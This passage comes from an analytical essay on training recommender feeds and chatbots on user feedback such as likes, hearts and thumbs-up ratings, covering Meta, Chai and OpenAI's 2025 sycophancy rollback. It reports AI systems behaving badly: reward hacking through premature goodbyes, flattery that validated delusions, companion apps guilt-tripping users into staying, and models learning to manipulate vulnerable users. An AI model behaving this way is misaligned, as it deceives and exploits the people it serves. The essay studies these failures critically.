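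This is less drastic than it sounds, because people rarely press the button. Suppose a post has a 10% chance of a like from Ruth and a 0.1% chance of a "not interested". It gains 0.071 points and loses 0.056, so its score still rises overall. If the chance of a "not interested" doubles to 0.2%, the post loses 0.111 points, more than it gains, and drops in the ranking. The 29% rise in the weight was X's decision and doesn't show that users now reject posts more often.

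Mick also found that X now labels posts that push people to reply. X says it ignores predicted replies when ranking posts with that label, but Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is active because one switch is missing from the public code. These changes might make the feed calmer than the one people rated in 2023, but it would take another audit to find out.

### Choosing a feed for someone else

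In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Do Won Kim, Cody Buntain and Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 design a news feed for an invented person. Each participant picked a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative, said what values should guide that person's feed, and then chose and ranked posts from a set of 15. Afterwards, the participant compared this feed with one that ranked the same posts by Facebook engagement.

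The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put more trustworthy sources near the top, and most participants found them more satisfying. They were also about as politically mixed as the engagement feed. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content.

Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that following stated preferences needn't produce an echo chamber, which was a worry the Twitter audit raised. But the two studies asked different questions. Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues' participants said what somebody else ought to see, and people may recommend a more balanced feed to others than they would choose for themselves. Some of the difference may also come from the small sample or from the researchers' decision to include posts from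 both sides.

The invented person was sensibly intended to make participants less anxious to look respectable than they might be when describing their own tastes. But it also moved the question from what a person wants towards what is good for people. A platform that used such answers to rank Ruth's feed would show her what others think she should see. That might serve her well, but it is closer to paternalism than asking her directly would be.

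The researchers wanted to learn how people explain a gap between what they say they want and what they do, so they selected participants who had one. In an initial survey, people had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. A person had a gap if she reacted to low-quality news but gave that kind of post one coin or none. The researchers excluded the four people who had no gap.

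That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means we can't learn from the study how common the gap is, or what people without one would want. The test was also easy to pass. With ten coins for eight posts, someone who spread her coins almost evenly would give most posts exactly one, so a single reaction to a dubious post could be enough to qualify her. NewsGuard, a rating company, supplied the standard for which news sources were trustworthy.

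Four of the 20 participants produced feeds much like the engagement feed. Two of them did so on purpose, reasoning that a company wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust. These four participants included three of the sample's four Republicans, so a group with different politics might have designed quite different "ideal" feeds.

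### Letting users set the values

If every question has some content of its own, a platform could let users decide what their feeds should favour. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that does this for X. It uses a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user sets a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), and the system ranks posts by:

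score = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + w₁₉ × v₁₉

Each v is the post's score on a value, and each w is the user's slider setting. Ruth, for example, might set caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and the rest to 0. A post about a man who mends chairs for his elderly neighbours scores 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, so its total is 4. A post about winning a furniture prize scores 0 for caring and 6 for achievement, so its total is −3. A clip about the singers' feud expresses neither value, so its total is 0 and it ranks above the post about the furniture prize.

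The researchers tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In one experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds built from their own X accounts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to them. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, while those who changed more than one did so about 62% of the time.

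So people can see the sliders' effect, though less clearly when they express more than one wish. Recognising a feed doesn't mean that they prefer it or are better off with it, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say that a longer study is needed to learn whether people would choose such feeds over time. Participants' slider settings matched their personal values only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.39. Some of the mismatch is noise, but a person can also value tradition without wanting to read about it.

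The value-ranked feeds had almost nothing in common with X's order, which tended to favour posts expressing pleasure and novelty. The researchers call the result of engagement ranking "far from value-neutral". Their evidence is about the ranking's effects, and almost no ranking is neutral in its effects, including theirs. But their system lets the user see and change some of the values in the ranking.

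### What the designer still decides

Someone had to choose which values users could adjust. Schwartz's list is a better choice than most because it is broad and psychologists have tested it in many countries. But it has no slider for accuracy, even though 11 of the 20 young adults who designed feeds named trustworthiness or accuracy as a guiding value. The researchers also renamed some values to make them easier to understand, changing "universal concern" to "equality" and "dominance" to "power". Some people who would turn up "universal concern" might not turn up "equality", particularly if they associate the word with a political party.

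The scoring also limits what a user can ask for. A post gets 0 for a value if it is unrelated to that value or contradicts it. If Ruth turns tolerance up to 1, tolerant posts will rise, but a bigoted post will get the same tolerance score as a cake recipe. To move the bigoted post down, she would have to find another value it expresses and turn that one down.

Kim and colleagues warn that sliders reflect their designers' judgments about what a good feed looks like and may nudge users towards those judgments. They suggest letting people describe the feed they want in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed menu, and having a language model turn the description into a ranking. But if Ruth asks for "more factual" posts, the results will depend partly on whether the model treats an opinion column with accurate figures as factual, and she may never learn whether it does.

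The default settings may matter even more than which values users can choose from. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system, every slider starts at 0 and tied posts stay in X's order, so someone who changes nothing gets the engagement feed. Even a user who sets all 19 sliders chooses only among a few hundred posts that X has already selected for her. The researchers had no access to a larger pool, but a platform that adopted the design would have to decide at what stage to apply the user's values.

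It would also have to decide how much users can filter out. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry that people will shut out every value they don't share, and suggest a cap that would keep each user's choices within some range of other users' choices. This might protect people from narrow feeds and protect public debate from the effects of those feeds. But if the cap is meant to protect users from their own choices, it is a paternalistic limit on a tool meant to give them control.

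Other people never use the controls, often because they don't know about them. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed American YouTube users and weighted the answers to match the age and gender of the site's adult users. They found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed and about 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel", though nearly everyone knew about the dislike button.

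They also tested the buttons in August 2022 with automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, and then tried 40 times to get rid of that topic using a single method. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage, more than any other method. Mozilla's volunteers had found the same button far less useful, but they pressed it on all kinds of videos and kept using YouTube normally, while the automated accounts did nothing except reject one topic. No method had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video.

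People who had used the buttons misjudged them, rating "Don't recommend channel" as more effective than "Not interested", although "Don't recommend channel" removed only 49% of the unwanted recommendations in the test. It removes the rejected channel, but similar videos from other channels can replace it. That will satisfy someone who wanted to avoid one presenter, but a person trying to avoid the whole topic may not notice at first that it is still being recommended.

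These findings make silence hard to interpret. If Ruth has never pressed "Not interested" on a feud clip, she may like the clips, or she may never have opened the button's menu. If YouTube treated silence like hers as contentment, it would count many people as satisfied because they don't know how to complain. X's predictions give silent users some protection but, like YouTube's predicted survey answers, they may be inaccurate for people who never respond.

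A platform could instead make everyone choose their values before showing them anything. That would remove the default, but some of the young adults Kim and colleagues interviewed doubted that people would care enough to choose well. One said that many users have no strong preference, and another that a person may feel liberal on some days and not on others. Someone who just wants to see the posts will probably rush through the sliders, and the platform will record choices she hardly thought about as her values.

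## Heart reactions as a reward for Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Meta trained the chatbot to earn more of these hearts. Companies usually train chatbots on the judgments of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han and colleagues object that this optimises for preferences defined by researchers "rather than authentic signals of the end user".

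A heart is authentic in that a real user left it without being paid to, but it might still be a poor guide to what she wants. Han and colleagues say they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction and treat hearts only as a practical proxy for it. They are therefore replacing one proxy with another, and they need a reason to prefer the new one.

### Judging a signal by whether people come back

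Han and colleagues name several signals they could have used: thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of her next message, and whether she returns the next day. They admit that the choice often begins with "vibes". They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction.

To check the last of these, they chose retention as their measure of long-term satisfaction. A user counted as retained if she was active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. They tested how well three signals from a user's first day predicted retention, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts she wrote that day.

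| First-day signal | Change in the odds of retention for a ten-point rise in the signal |
|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs up | +5% |
| Thumbs down | −7% |

The odds are the chance that a user stays divided by the chance that she leaves. If 40% of users normally stay, raising the odds by 8% increases that share to just under 42%.

Hearts best predicted whether users stayed, though thumbs down did nearly as well. The test doesn't show that hearts make anyone stay, since people who give hearts on their first day may already be keener on chatbots. Han and colleagues also favoured hearts because they tended to accompany encouraging replies. That preference relies on a judgment about what makes a reply good.

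Using retention as the test assumes that a chatbot serves people well if they keep using it. This is a desire theory based on choices over a couple of weeks rather than at a single moment. Retention has an advantage over session length because people usually decide to come back when they aren't in the middle of a conversation. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who returns doesn't expect to lose by visiting, though she may gain almost nothing.

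People also stop using the chatbot for good reasons. If Ruth uses it to write a difficult letter to her landlord, and the letter works, she may not need the chatbot again. She would count as a failure, while someone who grew lonelier and chatted every night would count as a success.

OpenAI uses a similar test. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. A New York Times report quoted in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* gives some reason to doubt that evidence. Employees told the Times that when OpenAI tested versions of an April 2025 update, one stood out because users preferred it and were more likely to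 come back to it daily. OpenAI later rolled the update back because it had made the model too agreeable.

A company can also raise retention without improving its chatbot's answers. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes a Business Insider report on a project to have Meta's customisable chatbots message people first. One aim in the project's guidelines was "re-engagement and user retention". If someone returns because a chatbot messaged her, her return is weak evidence of whether its last answer was good.

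### Earlier chatbots trained to keep people talking

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014. Zhou, Li and colleagues describe in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) how they optimised it for the expected number of turns in a conversation, which reached an average of 23. A bland question like "what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, so they averaged the number of turns over one to six months, reasoning that few people would return to a dull chatbot.

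But users who have long conversations don't always visit often. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the 10% of users who had the longest sessions with Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, had fewer sessions than average.

A company called Chai ran into the same conflict when it trained on engagement directly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models to predict what users would do after a reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one that scored highest. The researchers compared three reward models with having none:

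| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A company that wanted long conversations would pick the first model, and one that wanted people to come back would pick the third. Irvine and colleagues note that businesses often aim for retention.

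The choice of signal can also change how a chatbot behaves. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained several scoring models on conversations with BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, each with a different signal. When the signal was whether the user replied, 24.5% of the chatbot's messages were controversial and 12.5% were unfriendly, up from 17% and 9% for the original chatbot. When the signal was a joyful reply of at least five words, the figures fell to 8.5% and 6%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot based on whether users replied may have provoked people into answering. They also warn that a chatbot trained to avoid controversy may avoid serious subjects such as injustice.

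### From a heart to a reward

About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples, each containing a reply, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label of 1 if the user left a heart or 0 if not. They oversampled replies with hearts so that these made up 10% of the examples. The model estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart, which they call P[Love].

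The reward model predicts hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But we can't infer from this whether hearts track satisfaction.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Two other reward models, built on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the researchers adjusted it towards the one with the highest combined score. Each version received at least a million prompts in live tests.

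| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The smaller rise is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user may leave many hearts.

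Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts went up. A gap of 0.25 in helpfulness scores means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time, so the loss is noticeable but not drastic.

The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. When one user said her day was going badly, the original chatbot ended its reply by asking what was on her mind. The version with a weight of 0.1 ended with reassurance and a list of resources.

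Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the three versions came back, although they chose hearts partly for their link with retention. Their earlier first-day test gives little reason to expect a visible effect. A 28% rise in hearts per message is only 0.028 percentage points. If the first-day test also counted hearts per message, that rise would correspond to only about 0.02% higher odds of retention.

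### When a goodbye counts as success

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version that gave hearts more weight overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!". When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

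Chai's system, by contrast, labelled the chatbot's last message before the user left as unengaging, so even a graceful goodbye counted as a failure.

Training a chatbot on such labels can teach it to keep people from leaving, and some companion apps do try to. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted with six companion apps and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases the app answered with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that it had something more to tell. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. The study doesn't show that the apps learned this from engagement data. But a reward for continued conversation would favour these messages,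 whereas a reward for hearts would favour letting people leave, and sometimes ending the conversation before they wanted to.

Han and colleagues call the excessive goodbyes "reward hacking", which means raising a score by exploiting something that is only correlated with quality. They must be judging quality by something other than hearts, since the version that said goodbye most also received the most hearts.

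The researchers could reply that the reward model made a mistake. Perhaps it predicted that users would love the early goodbyes, when the extra hearts came from the warmer tone. That is quite plausible for the user typing gibberish, and counting the hearts on premature goodbyes would test it. But even if the count showed that users did love them, the researchers would probably still object to a chatbot that answers a greeting by saying it was nice chatting, as one of their examples does. That objection would be reasonable, but it would rest on the researchers' own view of a good conversation and would overrule the users' signal.

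### One message in a thousand

The reward model also learns from the other 999 messages, because it treats a message without a heart as a negative example. If Ruth reads an excellent answer about fixing a loose chair joint and goes to her workshop without leaving a heart, the answer gets a 0. The chatbot's warm farewell after she talks about a quarrel with her sister gets a 1 if she leaves a heart on it.

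Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate two things that a reaction combines:

reaction = (the user likes the reply) × (the user acts on it by reacting)

A heart appears only if a person both likes a message and reacts to it. Suppose 90% of people like the chatbot's repair advice and one in 2,000 of them leaves a heart, while 60% like its comforting messages and one in 200 of them leaves a heart. Repair advice then gets a heart 0.045% of the time, and comforting messages get one 0.3% of the time, nearly seven times as often. A system trained on hearts would therefore favour comforting messages, even though more people liked the advice.

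Wang and colleagues try to correct for this by estimating both how likely people are to like a reply and how likely they are to react to one they like. They prove that their method removes the bias if both estimates are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the records show only the product of the two. A heart rate of 0.3% could mean that 60% of people like the messages and one in 200 of them reacts, or that 30% like them and one in 100 reacts. To tell these apart, the researchers need an assumption beyond the heart data. Their experiments support the method, but they used datasets where they already knew the preferences and simulated the reactions.

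Refusals raise a different problem, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot turns down a request. Meta's reward model therefore sometimes penalised refusals that the researchers considered proper. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, and they relied on the safety reward to compensate. *WildReward* (2026) found that users in real conversations often respond negatively to correct refusals, and that adjusting for this improved a reward model's performance on safety tests. Both groups of researchers put a judgment about safety above the user's reaction. As with YouTube's overrides, this is paternalism only where the aim is to protect the user herself.

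A higher average can also hide what happens to a minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Han and colleagues don't report anything like this at Meta. But hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, so a test of the average rate of heart reactions would be a poor way to look for it.

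### Annotators aren't users either

The best defence of Meta's method is that the usual alternative, using annotators, has the same weakness. Annotators read other people's conversations and apply guidelines that researchers wrote. They can't know whether Ruth's chair still wobbles, or whether a message about her sister comforted her. If annotators prefer a drier tone than users do, a company that relies only on annotators will make its chatbot colder than users want and may never find out.

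This is a good reason to use hearts as evidence of what users want, but not to treat them as the authority on it. Han and colleagues don't do so in practice, since they gave annotators' judgments a combined weight of 1 and hearts at most 0.3. The researchers, rather than the users or annotators, decided that 0.1 struck a "healthy balance" between hearts and helpfulness.

Meta's later work on its AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, relied more on annotators. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) state that their goal is to increase engagement. They tried predicting hearts but kept only two user signals, thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used those only to help select training examples.

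They concluded that such signals were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also tended to reward the final answer rather than clarifying questions, so a chatbot trained on their reactions would learn to give long answers instead of asking what users meant.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long tests with real users. Meta was using annotators' judgments again, but now to predict what would keep users chatting. A company can therefore train on different people's judgments and still define success the same way.

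To try to fill in the missing reactions, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on logs of real conversations to produce private thoughts and a rating after every reply (*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*). Training a chatbot on these ratings worked as well as using a separate language model as the judge, and took less than half the computing power. A simulated Ruth would rate the advice about the chair instead of leaving it at 0, but her rating would be a model's guess, like YouTube's predicted survey answers.

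## Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT and the moment at which people are asked

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on these ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The company later published two fairly candid accounts of its mistake, though both are its own version of events.

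Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy, the usual name for this fault, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through answers that exploit quirks in the people judging them but are no better. A sycophantic answer can collect as many thumbs-ups as a good one.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains GPT-4o on several reward signals at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company chooses these signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave.

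The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It doesn't claim that the ratings were the only cause.

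An example with invented figures shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose Ruth tells ChatGPT that she plans to quit her job and sell stools. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Two engineers each propose moving a tenth of the total weight from the primary reward to predicted thumbs-ups.

| Weight on primary reward / thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
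|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 (before) | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 (either change alone) | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 (both changes) | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Each engineer tests her own change separately, sees that the frank answer still scores higher, and approves the change. With both changes in place, the flattering answer scores higher overall, although the primary reward is still higher for the frank one. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights or describe the primary reward, so outsiders can't tell how closely this example resembles what happened.

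A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation. The company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to this account, OpenAI asked people for feedback at the wrong moment, while the later account puts more blame on how much weight the company gave their ratings. Both could be true, but they call for different fixes.

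### The decision to launch

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of this. It writes that it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

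The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

The A/B tests and the testers' judgments both relied on people's reactions to the same model, so choosing between them was not a choice between data and intuition. Users responded to whether they liked an answer, while testers judged it by the Model Spec, which they knew well, and by their own taste. An A/B test can measure liking far more precisely than a few testers can measure anything, but that doesn't mean liking is the right thing to measure.

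OpenAI's decision was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. When users enjoy something and a few employees feel vaguely uneasy about it, a company that sides with the employees is putting their taste above its customers'. Testers also dislike some changes that turn out well.

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, but it may have overruled a specific and accurate warning. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic. Management reportedly approved it anyway because users came back to it more often.

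An earlier sign came in March, when the company's leaders received a wave of emails from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT, according to the investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The Decoder says the chatbot was validating delusions in some of these conversations. People who feel a chatbot understands them as nobody has before will presumably give it a thumbs-up.

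The update caused a public backlash, and OpenAI says it watched user feedback, among other signals, that weekend. Someone who favours following users could therefore argue that users corrected the mistake themselves once enough of them had tried the update. But the people who complained may not have been the ones who pressed thumbs-up, and OpenAI doesn't report that the ratings fell. It also says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and a user whose anger ChatGPT has just endorsed may be content with the answer.

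OpenAI concluded that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It could misinterpret the ratings only if they were evidence of something else, which might be what users would approve of if they knew more, or what is good for them. OpenAI doesn't say which, but either way, users liking a model isn't enough to justify launching it.

### What OpenAI promised afterwards

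OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a model's launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Most of these changes give its own staff more power.

In its first account, OpenAI promised users more control. It wrote that one default personality couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, so it would let them choose among several. It was also exploring ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on the defaults. These promises conflict with its other promises when a user chooses to be flattered. OpenAI limited users' control to what is "safe and feasible", which leaves the company to decide such cases. It has since accommodated users somewhat. The Decoder reports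 that it later brought back a warmer tone because people missed GPT-4o's friendliness.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it cared most about whether people leave ChatGPT "having done what you came for". It also said it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". One of its examples doesn't fit the first aim very well. If someone asks whether she should break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons, but not to give her the answer she came for. OpenAI may well be right, but its decision must rest on a view of what would help her.

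In the same statement, the company says the one test it holds itself to is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This doesn't test what the user wants. People are often stricter on behalf of those they love than those people would be for themselves, and the young adults who designed a news feed for an invented reader may have been stricter too.

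OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*), and promised at the same time not to optimise for time spent there. Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that the promise will be hard to keep and hard to measure, because even a small rise in engagement can bring in much more advertising money. OpenAI said in *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* in March that its advertising principles were still guiding the trial, and in May that it would extend the trial to five more countries. The promise rules out optimising for time spent, but doesn't settle how much a thumbs-up should count against a return visit, or against a benefit that the user notices only months later.

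### What a later judgment adds

Suppose Ruth gives the flattering answer a thumbs-up, quits her job, and sells four stools in the next six months. If ChatGPT asked her again, she would probably press thumbs-down. Her second judgment is better informed, because she now knows what happened when she followed the advice. This is the best reason to prefer later judgments. Even someone who thinks only her desires count can accept it, because she wanted a livelihood and was mistaken in April about how to get one.

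However, waiting to ask her can also make her rating less reliable. If she takes the frank advice and stays in her job, and her employer then goes bankrupt, she may give good advice a low rating because of bad luck. She may also have forgotten what ChatGPT told her.

A more serious problem is that advice can change the person who later judges it. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) describes a study by Myra Cheng. People who had talked to an affirming AI became 25% more convinced that they were right than those who had talked to a non-affirming one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, repair the situation or change their behaviour. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* reports that, in an experiment with more than 2,400 participants, people trusted the agreeable AI more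 and were more willing to return to it for advice.

Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her sister, and ChatGPT tells her that she did nothing wrong. A month later she may still rate that advice highly because she still believes it. Her sister, who never got an apology, can't rate it. Tracking whether users return won't necessarily reveal the problem either, since the version that OpenAI withdrew had done well on that measure. So a company can't rely on asking for ratings later to filter out flattery.

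Researchers need to ask the same people the same questions twice to isolate the effect of timing. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* describes a study that did this with 258 participants, who either discussed a conflict in their relationship with a chatbot called Amanda or did a writing exercise about it. They rated the problem, the relationship and their own well-being immediately afterwards, and 240 of them did so again two weeks later. This design can show whether a benefit lasts, but not which ratings to act on if the two sets differ.

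### A writing assistant that asks questions first

A writing assistant can also delay the user by making her think before it produces anything. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested one at Microsoft Research, in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They asked 297 American workers to write two briefs with a chatbot's help, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and one on introducing hybrid work at a client company.

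For the first brief, about half of the participants used an ordinary chatbot beside an editable document. The others had the same chatbot, but after their first request it showed them a panel with questions about what message they wanted to convey, who would read it, and what the reader should do. A second panel offered choices about the analysis, the structure and the issues to cover. The chatbot wrote a draft only after both panels. Everyone wrote the second brief with the ordinary chatbot, so the researchers could see whether any benefit lasted without the questions.

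| | Questions first | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental workload on the first brief (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Time on the second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Recalled the topic of the first brief about three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Recalled the topic of the second brief | 54.4% | 38.0% |

The questions improved the briefs. On a scale from 1 to 4, a language model scored the first briefs written with the questions only about 0.09 points higher. Human raters, who read a sample of 107 briefs across the two tasks, scored them 0.44 points higher. The second briefs by the same people were also better, by 0.07 points according to the model and 0.43 according to the human raters.

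Yet people who had answered the questions rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale, and they felt less in control. If Microsoft trained the AI on those ratings, the AI would learn to stop asking questions.

The results on memory are weaker than the percentages suggest. Only 159 people returned for the follow-up. The two groups dropped out at nearly the same rate, which is reassuring, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. The study wasn't preregistered, and the scoring was lenient, since participants got credit for naming the topic of either brief. Those who answered questions had spent 11 minutes longer on the first brief, which might explain why they remembered it better. But they also remembered the second brief better, after spending hardly any longer on it.

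The experiment by Kewenig and colleagues compares people's opinion of the assistant with the quality of a document and a test of memory. It doesn't compare an early opinion with a later one, because people weren't asked three days later whether the assistant had been helpful. Someone could recall the four-day week perfectly and still think the questions had wasted her time.

### Liking a chatbot and learning from it

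According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the user's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular chatbot with its default behaviour. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more, and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies.

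Here the conflict doesn't depend on a delay, because people can say right after a conversation both whether they liked it and whether they feel they learned something. A company could ask "Did you learn anything?" as promptly as "Did you like this answer?", and might train a very different chatbot as a result. OpenAI's first explanation for its failure, that it had relied on short-term feedback, is therefore incomplete, because it could have asked a different question at the same moment.

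People can also misjudge how much they have learned. Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which students who took an active part in class learned more but felt that they had learned less. Hall and Hart treat longer replies as a sign of deeper thought, which is reasonable, but people also write at length when they are defending themselves. Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone later made a better decision, and each person had only one conversation.

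The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one. Lee attributes this to training on people's approval. The GPT-4o episode makes that plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how the chatbots were trained. The behaviour may not be hard to change. Lee describes a Georgia Institute of Technology study that simulated 1,280 conversations with deluded users across eight models. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the answers affirming delusions by 73.8%.

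But sometimes people need agreement. An expert told TechRadar that validation can help people accept their experiences and acknowledge their pain, but that it becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful behaviour. On the night of a break-up, someone may be better off with comfort than with a list of her faults, even if she would learn more from the list.

### The user who wanted a quick essay

The people who found Microsoft's questions unhelpful may have been right. The questions took them 11 minutes, and some of them complained about having to specify everything up front in a short time. They were writing for a city and a client that didn't exist, so they had little reason to remember the topic three days later. If Ruth has to write a brief for a meeting she considers pointless, she may sensibly want to finish an adequate one quickly and spend the rest of the evening at her workbench.

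CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, based on interviews in the United States and India, quotes a student who tells ChatGPT, "I have an exam in 10 minutes" and asks for a simple explanation. A chatbot that responded by asking about the student's learning goals would not help.

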